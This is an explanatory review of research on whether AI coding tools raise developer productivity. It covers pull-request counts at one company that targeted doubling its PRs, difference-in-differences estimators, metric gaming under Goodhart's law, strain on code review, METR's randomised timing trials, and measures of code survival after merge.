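Developers are most tempted to split the same work into more PRs when the count is itself a target, as at the company that set out to double its PRs. Cui and colleagues don't report the size of PRs in their trials. At Microsoft, PRs rose by 27% and commits by 18%, so the average PR contained about 7% fewer commits (1.18 ÷ 1.27 is 0.93). Splitting would lower that average, but both estimates are so uncertain that the drop may be noise.

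Heilman and colleagues tested for splitting directly by grouping PRs by the number of files they changed. Splitting should mainly increase the number of small PRs, but the steepest rise was in PRs that changed seven or more files, which were 70% more common in high-use weeks than in weeks without Copilot. This is the best evidence against splitting in any of these studies. Murphy-Hill and colleagues concede that their measure rewards small, frequent PRs, but they didn't repeat the size test for command-line agents.

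Tests of PR size can mislead because AI tools may write more code than a person would for the same job. Suppose a developer used to submit a change of 100 lines as one PR. With AI, the same change takes 200 lines, and the developer submits it as two PRs of 100 lines each. The PR count has doubled and the average size is unchanged, although the work is the same. In Sarkar's study, the lines and files per PR did not change significantly, but longer code split across more PRs would also produce that result. Counting files, as Heilman and colleagues did, is less sensitive to verbose code, though an agent that edits more files than necessary would still inflate the count.

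Lines of code are an even worse measure of output than pull requests or commits. In a 2024 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues compared programmers at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group who used its coding model, CodeFuse, with similar programmers whose teams had not heard about it. The users produced over 50% more code, but the gain was statistically significant only among junior staff. If CodeFuse wrote three lines where a programmer would have written two, that alone would produce a 50% increase. Junior staff may also have been more willing to accept long suggestions unedited, so the difference by seniority is hard to interpret too.

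The concern about easier tasks applies mainly to comparisons between weeks. In a randomised trial, easy weeks are equally likely in both groups, so they can't explain a difference unless the tool itself leads developers to pick easier work. Heilman and colleagues partly checked for easier tasks by separating out PRs that changed only configuration or documentation files. The other PRs rose by 58% in high-use weeks, compared with 40.5% for all PRs, so a shift towards configuration and documentation doesn't explain the increase. But a one-line correction to source code is also easy, and their check doesn't separate such corrections from harder work. They list easier tasks as a threat they can't exclude.

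Longer hours are a problem even for the randomised trials, because Copilot could have led its users to spend more of the week coding, and Cui and colleagues had no record of hours. Only Heilman and colleagues adjusted for hours. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite that adjustment as some reassurance about their own comparison of weeks. The two studies share an author and an employer, and Heilman and colleagues left out command-line agents. They measured effort as time in a code editor or browser, which would also work badly for those agents, because an engineer directs them from a command-line window and they can keep working while the engineer is in a meeting.

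## A worked case of one company that doubled its pull requests

One company's records are detailed enough to test most of these objections on the same developers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software business emailed the engineering staff a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged PRs per engineer per month. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He and five colleagues analyse the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 PRs. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, and the researchers agreed not to name it.

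The setting made a large effect more likely. The company builds AI features into its own product and paid for Cursor and later Claude Code with no limit on use. The researchers consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### From 2.09 to 1.46

Between January and April 2025 the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

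This count uses PRs opened instead of PRs merged, and it leaves out developers who opened none that month. Either choice could have inflated the result, but counting merged PRs and including months when a developer had none gives an even larger rise, 2.31 times. Output also rose 2.3 times among the 246 people who were active throughout the study, so the increase didn't come from replacing slow developers with fast ones.

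The raw rise includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company that year. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers used the tools' logs to find the month each developer first used Cursor or Claude Code. They then used difference-in-differences to compare adopters with colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This analysis covers the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 451 adopted a tool and 113 never did. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues, but their output was not climbing in the months just before they adopted, so it is less likely that they took up AI during an existing rise.

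The preferred model has two parts for AI, a jump at adoption and a gain that grows with use:

log of monthly PRs = developer's usual level + month's level + 0.11 if adopted + 0.025 × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

The jump of 0.11 log points equals about 12% more PRs. At the level of use developers had reached by April 2026, the last term adds about another 0.27 log points, or 31%. Multiplying 1.12 by 1.31 gives 1.46, the study's headline estimate.

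The rest of the raw rise, a factor of about 1.43, is in the month's level, which captures anything that raised output across the company. Some of that may still be due to AI. For example, if automated reviewers helped everyone merge faster, that gain would be counted in the month's level, not as an effect of AI use. A looser version of the model, which replaces the monthly levels with a single term for the period after the announcement, gives 1.72 because it attributes more of the shared rise to AI use.

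The evidence is weaker for the part of the 1.46 attributed to accumulated use. Developers who finish more PRs also accumulate more AI-written lines, so the output may partly be causing the use. The researchers count only lines from earlier months, which reduces this problem without removing it, and they treat the relationship as an association. Because the model uses the logarithm of accumulated lines, the first thousand add 0.17 of the 0.27 log points, and an agent can write a thousand lines very quickly. The model therefore provides little evidence on whether developers learned slowly over many months or had a single jump in output that took a few weeks to appear.

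Better AI models came out during the same months. The researchers tried to measure their effect by adding a step for each release, and got changes of −12% for Sonnet 4.5, −19% for Opus 4.5 and +85% for Opus 4.6. They then added a step for an invented release in August 2025, when no new model had come out, and got −21%. These steps evidently pick up swings tied to the company's calendar, so the researchers can't use the data to separate the effect of better models from that of more practice.

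Developers' output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after adoption and 1.99 times after nine, but these estimates don't adjust for company-wide changes from month to month. People who started just after the announcement reached their ninth month in spring 2026, when output was rising steeply across the company, so adoption may not explain the whole increase.

### Why other estimators give smaller effects

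The researchers also estimated the average effect of adoption over all the following months, without a separate term for accumulated use. This estimate should be lower than 1.46 because it includes the early months as well as April 2026, but it also varies a lot with the method.

| Estimate | Log points | Ratio of PR counts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rise per active developer | 0.74 | 2.09 |
| Jump plus accumulated use, one term for the period after the announcement | 0.54 | 1.72 |
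| Jump plus accumulated use, monthly levels (preferred) | 0.38 | 1.46 |
| Average effect of adoption, one term for the period after the announcement | 0.354 | 1.42 |
| Average effect of adoption, monthly levels | 0.201 | 1.22 |
| Average effect, Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator | 0.162 (not significant) | 1.18 |
| Average effect, imputation estimator | 0.132 (significant only at the 10% level) | 1.14 |

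Statisticians developed the last two estimators because the standard regression can give wrong estimates when people adopt at different times. Suppose Ana starts using AI in February and Ben in March. AI gives Ana 2 extra PRs in February and 6 in March, and it gives Ben 2 in March. Comparing Ana with Ben in February gives the correct gain of 2. But the regression also compares Ben's change in March with Ana's. Ben's output rises by 2 while Ana's rises by 4, so AI seems to have reduced Ben's output by 2. The regression averages the two comparisons and finds no effect, although AI helped both people in every month they used it. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, call comparisons like Ben's "forbidden" because the treatment is already affecting the person used as a baseline.

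Both newer estimators avoid this by using only people who have not yet adopted as the baseline. The Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator measures how much output has changed among each month's adopters since just before they adopted, and subtracts the change among people still without AI. It then averages the results over all adoption months. The imputation estimator of Borusyak and colleagues first estimates each developer's usual output and the typical level in each month, using only data from when developers were not using AI. It uses these estimates to predict what adopters would have produced without AI, then averages the gap between actual and predicted output.

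Forbidden comparisons can't explain why the newer estimates are lower at this company. If the effect of AI grows with time, these comparisons normally make the standard estimate too low, as they did for Ana and Ben, so removing them should raise it. The researchers say the newer estimates are lower because the newer methods treat the company-wide rise of early 2026 as a calendar effect, not an effect of AI. This fits the fall from 42% to 22%, which comes only from adding monthly levels. It doesn't explain the further fall to 18% or 14%, because the 22% estimate already removes the shared rise.

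A contaminated baseline may explain part of it. By spring 2026 the newer estimators had to use mostly the 113 developers who never adopted as the baseline, and 36 of those had opened at least one PR that the company labelled as created by AI. They were presumably using tools that left no logs. If AI raised their output too, the newer estimators subtract some of the effect they are meant to measure. When the researchers counted the 36 as adopters and corrected the start dates of 87 others, the standard estimate rose from 42% to 51%.

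Developers also joined and left the company, and months with no PRs drop out of the analysis. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) reanalysed 355 estimates from 40 papers and found that old and new estimators often disagree on data with such gaps.

The newer methods are also less precise. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) found that standard errors in economics papers were on average 40% larger with Callaway–Sant'Anna-type estimators and 9% larger with imputation. At this company the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimate was not significant even at the 10% level, so its standard error must be about 0.10 log points or more. Its 95% interval therefore runs from below zero to at least 42%, which is compatible with both no effect and the largest of the standard results. The most defensible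 reading of the table is an average gain of roughly 14% to 22%. The 1.46 estimate is for a later month and heavier use, and it depends more on the model.

### Testing for a gamed count

Staff can respond to a target by raising the number without doing more useful work. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after measures of money that central banks had adopted as targets stopped tracking inflation. The familiar wording comes from Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities.

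*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. Splitting one PR into two is an example of the weak form, since the count doubles and the work is the same. Merging careless code that colleagues later have to repair would be an example of the strong form.

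Output barely moved in June 2025, when it should have jumped if the announcement had prompted people to pad their counts straight away. This is some evidence against padding, but a developer with a year to meet a target has little reason to start in the first week. The pressure is greatest near the deadline, and output rose most steeply in the last few months before it. AI also makes padding easier, so a padded count could start rising when a developer adopts the tools, just as a genuine one would.

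The median PR grew, whereas splitting the same work into more PRs should have made it smaller. The share of PRs with ten or fewer changed lines fell from 31% to 22%. In the looser model, April 2026 levels of use correspond to 1.8 times as many PRs per developer as before and 2.2 times as many changed lines. The number of files per PR hardly changed, though, so some of the extra lines may be wordier code. The evidence is also weaker for the jump at adoption. With monthly levels in the model, PRs rose by 15% at adoption, while the 6% rise in changed lines was indistinguishable from zero.

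Developers could instead pad the count with trivial work such as routine updates to third-party packages. The researchers sorted PRs by their titles and branch names, and found that bug fixes grew 2.6 times, new features 2.1 times and maintenance 1.9 times. A third of the PRs had titles that fitted no category, and these grew least. Part of the shift may come from a change in titles, because AI tools write more regular ones. The researchers could classify the titles of 78% of AI-labelled PRs, compared with 63% of the others. The growth in bug fixes could mean that developers were clearing old faults, or that there were more new faults to fix.

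Longer working time explains only a little of the rise. At April 2026 levels of use, the looser model estimates 13% more active days a month and 59% more PRs per active day, so extra days account for about a fifth of the increase. Workdays may also have become longer. The share of activity outside a developer's normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, and the time between the first and last recorded event of the day rose from 4.7 to 5.6 hours. These figures exaggerate any change in hours, because every extra PR or commit adds a timestamp. Even if we take them at face value, and assume that working time grew in proportion to both the number of active days and the daily time span, which the model estimates rose by 1.1 hours, total hours would be up by about 39% and PRs per hour would still be up by 29%.

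The checks make simple padding an unlikely explanation for most of the increase. They can't show that the extra PRs were worth merging, because the researchers had neither the company's issue tracker nor its release records. A developer could meet the target by choosing jobs that an agent finishes quickly and putting off the awkward ones, and the quick jobs would still produce PRs of a reasonable size that count as features and fixes. The researchers suggest comparing the company with similar firms that adopted AI without making PR counts an official goal, which would put a limit on how much of the gain comes from the target.

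### What happened to code review

The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, faster than the number per developer, because more developers were active. The number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

Software did much of the extra reviewing. The share of PRs that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed near 50%. People still wrote more reviews with comments overall, because the total number of PRs had tripled. But the typical reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout, and handled the rising load by approving about twice as many without comment.

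*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* also compares PRs that carry the company's AI label with other PRs by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the announcement, AI-labelled PRs took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge, and 22% longer from first commit to merge. They drew about 9% more human comments but needed no more rounds of revision. The researchers interpret the delay as a review bottleneck. It could equally come from the PR's author, who may be slow to answer comments while supervising agents on other tasks. AI use also wasn't randomly assigned, so developers may have used it for changes that were harder to review in ways that size doesn't capture.

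Company-wide figures can hide the delay. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of PRs took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. This figure fell in early 2026 because more PRs skipped written human review. Among PRs that received such a review, the same measure was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise.

### Reverts per developer and the share reverted

The share of PRs that developers later reverted stayed flat or fell slightly, although less human review might be expected to let more faulty code through. The number of reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times its earlier level, but the number of PRs rose faster, to 1.8 times. Suppose a group of developers used to produce 100 PRs a month, 5 of them reverts, and now produces 180, 7 of them reverts. The number of reverts has risen by 40%, but their share has fallen from 5% to 3.9%.

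The share of PRs reverted better shows whether a typical change has become riskier, but the number of reverts matters more to the people who deal with failures, since each revert interrupts someone. Even if the share had stayed constant, the company as a whole would have had about three times as many reverts, because its total number of PRs tripled. A constant share is also less reassuring when fewer people are reading the code, because some faults may go unnoticed for longer.

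The researchers also looked for less obvious repairs by checking whether a PR's author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of the merge. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to do so after an AI-labelled PR, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a PR for a new feature, which a faulty merge wouldn't cause. Developers with AI-labelled PRs were apparently busier in general, with no clear sign that they spent more of their effort on repairs. The records didn't show which files a PR had changed, so a later fix may have had nothing to do with the earlier merge.

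### Where the gain appeared and what it cost

The increase was much larger in newer code. In repositories created since 2022, adoption raised a developer's PRs by 44%, but in older ones the estimate was 12% and not statistically significant. These figures come from the looser method, which gave 42% overall. The older code includes a Ruby core that dates from 2012, and AI tools may work less well on such code. Developers may instead have shifted their work toward newer repositories. The company went from about 500 repositories to more than 1,000 during the study, and someone who spends more of the week in new repositories will open more PRs there with or without AI.

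Job level made less difference. Gains ranged from 27% for ordinary engineers to 42% for senior ones, but the differences were not statistically significant. Managers gained 86%, from a low starting point.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per active developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about 20 times as much. At 44.3 PRs per developer, $856 is about $19 per PR. But most of those PRs would have existed without AI, so each additional one cost more. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, about 14 of the 44.3 were additional, at $61 each. If AI instead raised output by the 22% average, only 8 were additional, at $107 each. Both estimates exclude spending on other AI tools and the time spent reviewing the extra code.

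## Timing tasks done with and without AI

In a timed trial, somebody defines the task before anyone knows whether AI will be allowed on it. Chance then decides the condition, the developer does the work, and the researchers compare the hours:

change in task time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Because the tasks are listed before work begins, splitting one job into two pull requests doesn't improve the result. The result still depends on who chooses the tasks.

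Researchers can write one exercise and give it to everyone. All the times are then for the same job, and automatic tests can determine when it is finished. But each person can do the exercise only once, so the study compares different people, some much faster than others. The participants also start in code they have never seen, without the knowledge that makes them quick in their daily work.

Researchers can instead use developers' own backlogs, the lists of bugs and features they already planned to work on. Each developer can do some of these tasks with AI and some without. Because the tasks differ, researchers need many of them and a good measure of how hard each one was.

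### Exercises set by researchers

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022, just before Copilot's public release, and randomly gave 45 of them the tool. Everyone had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. The clock started when a participant copied the starting code and stopped at the first version that passed all twelve tests. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, with more for faster work. Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a 55.8% reduction with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%.

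The recorded times included breaks, which can skew the averages in groups this small. All four times above 300 minutes came from the group without Copilot, although the result held when the researchers excluded them. The averages also leave out people who didn't finish, who made up 22% of the Copilot group and 30% of the other. If those people were the slowest, the true gap was probably larger. The exercise favoured AI because public code contains many simple web servers that the model could have trained on. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

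*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at Google that used an exercise closer to company work. In summer 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 96 engineers to do it with or without three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and one that edits code from a written instruction. The engineers had to turn an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines into a service that logs messages from an imaginary product. They needed to search Google's codebase, edit several kinds of file, and build and test the result. The researchers used Google's logs to measure the time each engineer spent in the code editor and related tools.

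In Paradis and colleagues' trial at Google, AI reduced task time by about 21%, after adjustment for differences such as seniority and daily coding hours. They describe the confidence interval as large, and *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) notes that adjusting for other factors weakened the statistical significance. The trial is decent evidence that AI saves time, but its estimate of how much is unreliable. Google's engineers could already use these features in their normal work, so some people in the comparison group had to give up tools they were used to. That could make the saving look larger than it would be for engineers who had never had them.

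Borg (2025) found a median time saving of 30.7% in a study from late 2024, and an estimated 55.9% for habitual AI users. Those users may have become better with AI through practice, or the people AI helps most may be more likely to become habitual users.

### How METR ran its early-2025 trial

METR's 16 developers had worked on their repositories for an average of five years and made about 1,500 commits each. On average, the repositories were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. They included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and jsdom, which imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

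Each developer listed real issues, splitting long ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Coin flips then assigned 136 tasks to the AI group and 110 to the group without AI. On AI tasks, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among Anthropic's best models at the time. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI, including AI autocomplete. They did the tasks in any order, usually recorded their screens, and submitted the finished code to the project's normal review.

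Becker and colleagues had developers report their active working time in two parts, before and after review. This included time spent on corrections but not time spent waiting for a reviewer. For 27 tasks that had no review by the end of the study, the researchers filled in the average correction time from the same condition. As an extreme test, they instead assumed that these corrections took an hour in one condition and no time in the other, which gave a slowdown of 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour. Self-reporting doesn't seem to have distorted the result. Among tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own figures.

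The main estimate comes from this regression:

log of task time = constant + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log of forecast time without AI

Including the forecast makes the estimate more precise by removing much of the variation between easy and hard tasks. Developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment couldn't influence the forecasts. The estimate of β was 0.174, which corresponds to the 19% increase in time, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Tasks with AI took longer at nearly every point in the distribution, from the quickest to the slowest, so a few very slow tasks can't explain the increase. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

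The interval was calculated as if the 246 tasks were independent. It is a reasonable guide to the average effect for these 16 people, but if AI helps some developers and hinders others, a different 16 could have given a result outside it.

### Forecast, belief and measurement

Every group METR asked expected AI to save time on average. The developers' forecasts implied that tasks would take 24% less time with AI. On average, 34 economists predicted 39% less time and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38% less. After the study, the developers estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

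*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calculates from these figures that tasks took about 56% longer than developers expected (1.19 ÷ 0.76 is 1.57). This is correct only if the developers correctly predicted, on average, how long the tasks would take without AI.

The developers were otherwise fairly good at judging their tasks. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help, because it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, a third or more. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on completion time, and using the tools for months didn't correct the error.

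In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, participants instead underestimated the gain from Copilot. On average, they estimated that it had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain of 55.8% less time, or equivalently 126% more output per hour. Because people can err in either direction, no standard correction would turn a self-reported speedup into the real one.

In Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush, a lead author on METR's study, said the study does not fully explain the gap. Developers may have mistaken easier work for faster work. Some said tasks took less effort with AI, though another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended.

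### What may have slowed the developers down

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, and used the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle slightly more often. The researchers had labelled shorter recordings first, so these shares may not hold for longer tasks.

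Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way on the other nine. The table lists the five supported explanations and some of the others.

| Possible explanation | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers expected too much of AI and overused it | Supported | Forecasts and later beliefs both put the saving at 20% or more |
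| Developers already knew the code very well | Supported | The slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of task |
| The repositories were large and complex | Supported | Developers described AI making stray edits in large files |
| AI output was unreliable | Supported | Developers accepted under 44% of Cursor's output, and 56% often made major changes to AI code |
| AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project | Supported | Developers compared AI to a new contributor |
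| Developers had too little practice with the tools | Unclear | No clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor |
| AI led developers to do more than the task required | Unclear | Those who reported this were slowed down less |
| AI code needed more correction after review | Unclear | 15 minutes of corrections against 9, a difference that could be chance |
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Rejected | A 24% slowdown among people who used similar editors in both conditions |
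| Developers broke the rules or ignored the AI | Rejected | AI use in 3 of 54 recordings where it was forbidden, and no use in 16% of those where it was allowed |
| The AI models were out of date | Rejected | Most developers used leading models of the time |

Overoptimism is an important part of the explanation because AI use was optional, and developers who noticed that the tool was slowing them down could have stopped using it. The evidence on familiarity is weaker than it may appear from the table, because the researchers collected those ratings for only the second half of the tasks and warn that the trial is too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

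### Criticisms of the trial

Many critics blamed the slowdown on inexperience, arguing that using Cursor well is a different skill from asking a chatbot questions and that only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. METR gave each developer basic training in a live call. The slowdown was similar for people with and without earlier experience of Cursor, and it barely changed when the researchers excluded each person's first eight AI tasks. Neither result settles whether inexperience was the cause, because only one developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that person was faster with AI. Becker and colleagues accept that there could be a lot to learn beyond that point. They add that a heavy user's unaided skills may have declined, which would also make AI look better, but one developer is too few to tell which explanation is right.

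Developers were paid the same hourly rate with and without AI. Some readers objected that hourly pay rewards slow work, but it could produce a slowdown only if developers dawdled more on the AI tasks, for example by browsing social media while the agent ran. The researchers had considered a bonus for each finished task but feared that developers would split tasks or lower their standards. Peng could safely pay for speed because every participant had to pass the same twelve tests.

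Developers also knew which condition they were in and chose the order of their tasks. If they did the no-AI tasks when fresh and left the AI tasks for the evening, AI would look worse than it was. None of them reported doing this, but the researchers can't rule it out. The AI tasks may also have become larger. They contained more lines of code per forecast hour, though the difference was not statistically significant.

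Task selection was already a weakness in this first trial. Developers said the work was typical of their projects but on the small side. One participant later described withholding tasks from the trial that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, the trial missed some of the work where they expected AI to help most.

Becker and colleagues say that their results are compatible with large speedups in new projects or unfamiliar code, and they explicitly reject the most common misreading, that AI slows programmers down in general. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that the agent in the trial had limited abilities and that developers worked with it interactively instead of letting it run on its own. The 19% figure applies to tools from early 2025 and is no guide to the much stronger agents of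 late 2026.

### The late-2025 trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. The new recruits' projects were more varied, and some were smaller and newer. Many developers had by then switched to more independent agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR paid developers $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

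Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI changed task times.

The change since the first trial is clearer. Time with AI fell from 1.19 times the unaided time to 0.82 times, a 31% drop in the ratio. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a rough interval of 5% to 50% for that drop, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Better tools could explain it, but so could other differences between the trials. Six of the original developers did not return, the pay was lower, and people may have chosen their tasks differently.

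*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the public data and found a 6% time saving across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. Estimates for individual developers went up to 25%. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference, so the contrast between the two groups of tasks is probably exaggerated. TFD also doesn't give uncertainty intervals for these figures.

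### How missing tasks and people bias the estimate

METR considers this trial's data an unreliable signal, mainly because the tasks AI helps with most were likely to be missing. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI shortens six of them by only 10%, to 1.8 hours each, and the other four to half an hour each. The developer doesn't want to risk having to do those four without AI, so they keep some or all of them out of the trial.

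| Tasks submitted | Total hours if all done without AI | Total hours if all done with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 12.8 | −36% |
| Seven, with three of the best withheld | 14 | 11.3 | −19% |
| Six, with all four of the best withheld | 12 | 10.8 | −10% |

Random assignment works perfectly in every row, so the comparison is fair for the submitted tasks, but it provides no information about the withheld ones.

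Developers who decline to join a trial cause the same bias. METR found that a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour and on tasks they had chosen themselves. METR thinks this was mainly because developers expected more from AI than before, though the lower pay probably contributed. The trial can't separate the two effects because both changed at the same time.

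Developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If developers abandon the tasks that turn out to be hardest, the remaining no-AI tasks understate how long work without AI takes, which hides some of AI's benefit. Adjusting for developers' forecasts corrects only for difficulty they foresaw before starting.

METR concludes that its estimates are likely a lower bound on the true speedup. This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most, even if they misjudge how much it helps. In both trials, results were better on tasks where developers forecast larger time savings, which supports that assumption.

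The size of the bias is much harder to estimate. TFD tried a rough correction that assumes half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. For the missing tasks, it added the difference between high-forecast and other tasks, and for the missing developers, it used the developer with the largest estimated saving. This raises the overall saving from 6% to about 20%. TFD presents the figure as an illustration and deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI.

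Even so, the correction could be too small, because it relies on tasks that developers were willing to submit. One participant told METR they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, a saving of 90%. But that is the developer's own estimate, and the first trial showed that such estimates can be wrong. METR also believes that the selection affects only a minority of tasks and developers, which would limit the bias. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they withheld some tasks, but METR doesn't report how much of their working time those tasks took up.

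### Timing several agents at once

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, leaves the agent to work for 50 minutes, and then spends 15 minutes checking the result. The task now takes 25 minutes of the developer's attention, 58% less than by hand, but 75 minutes from start to finish, 25% more.

If a developer finishes a second task during the 50 minutes an agent spends working on the first, and records 75 minutes for the first task and 50 for the second, the same 50 minutes count twice.

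Active time is the right thing to record when studying how much work a person can do, and METR asked for it in the first trial's instructions. But someone who checks on three agents every few minutes can't accurately divide an hour among them. Screen recordings help less than they did in the first trial because one recording may now cover several tasks at once.

If the second task is a no-AI task, interruptions from the agent may lengthen it, and the trial would then count some of the time taken up by using AI as time spent working without it. That would make AI look better, the opposite of the effect of withheld tasks.

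### Timed studies since then

METR is considering going back to fixed tasks, among other alternatives. Developers could then no longer hold back the tasks that suit AI best, although those who dislike working without it could still refuse to take part. Two studies from 2026 used fixed tasks with time limits and got opposite results.

In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 62 people worked on programming tasks with AI and 14 without it, with 25 minutes to finish. A higher share of the AI group completed each subtask, and all ten participants who solved everything correctly had used AI. The last result is weak evidence that AI helped, because the AI group was more than four times as large. Even if AI made no difference, all ten would have come from that group about one time in nine.

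Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, studied four industrial robot programmers at AKE Technologies. The head of the team set six kinds of task based on real projects. On one day, each programmer did three with Claude Code and three without AI. Eight weeks later, three of the four did new versions of the same tasks with the conditions swapped. These three therefore did every kind of task both with and without AI, which removes much of the effect of individual skill from their results.

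On the first day, the programmers finished 3 of 12 tasks in time with the agent and 9 of 12 without it. On the second day, they finished 1 of 9 with it and 5 of 9 without it. The agent did best at writing many nearly identical robot movements. The programmer with the most AI experience took 18 minutes to do that task by hand on the first day and 15 minutes with the agent on the second.

A time limit makes average times misleading, because a task stopped at 60 minutes counts as 60 whether it needed five more minutes or five more hours. With a limit, the number of tasks finished is the better measure.

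Four people are too few to support a general estimate. The setting was also unfavorable for the agent. Customer data had to stay on the company's own server, so Claude Code ran on GPT-OSS 120B, a freely downloadable model much weaker than the best ones available in 2026. The programmers were used to graphical tools and found the command line unfriendly. They asked the agent to make every change, even adding or removing a comma, and it rewrote long stretches of code each time and lost parts that had been correct. Fares and Herbold expect people to improve with training and practice, and recommend following developers over a longer period instead of timing them on one or two days.

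## Following the code after it is merged

Task times and pull request (PR) counts don't measure what happens to code after it is merged. Every commit in the repository records which lines it added and removed, so researchers can follow a piece of code for as long as the project keeps its history.

### Five measures and how to compute them

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code survival | Added lines still present and unmodified after a stated time ÷ all added lines | A harmless edit counts as a loss |
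| Churn | Lines rewritten or deleted soon after they were added ÷ all added lines | Studies use different time limits and denominators |
| Revert rate | Merged PRs that someone later undid ÷ all merged PRs | Misses faults that developers repair in other ways |
| Defect rate | Bugs traced to the code ÷ PRs, lines or developers | Depends on who looks for bugs and how they label them |
| Complexity | A score for how hard the code is to follow, often summed over the whole codebase | The sum rises as the codebase grows |

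Researchers measure how long code survives with git blame, a command that lists the commit that last changed each line of a file. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran it in reverse. Starting from the merge, they found the last commit in which each added line still existed. The next commit changed or deleted the line.

The tracker has to follow each line as its position in the file changes. If someone inserts ten lines at the top of a file, everything below moves down by ten, and a tracker that checks the old line numbers reports changes that nobody made. Rahman and colleagues checked 299 lines by hand and found that about 36% of the changes reported by the position-based tracker were real, compared with 99% for the tracker that followed the line.

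GitClear, a company that sells code analytics, defines churn as the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them. It examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that churn was rising as AI assistants spread. This trend covers all code, so it can't show whether the lines developers rewrote were written by AI.

Reverts are easy to count because Git's revert command writes a standard message that identifies the commit it undoes. They are also rare, and a developer who fixes a fault by hand leaves no such message. A flat revert rate, like the one at the company that set out to double its PRs, is therefore weak evidence that quality did not decline.

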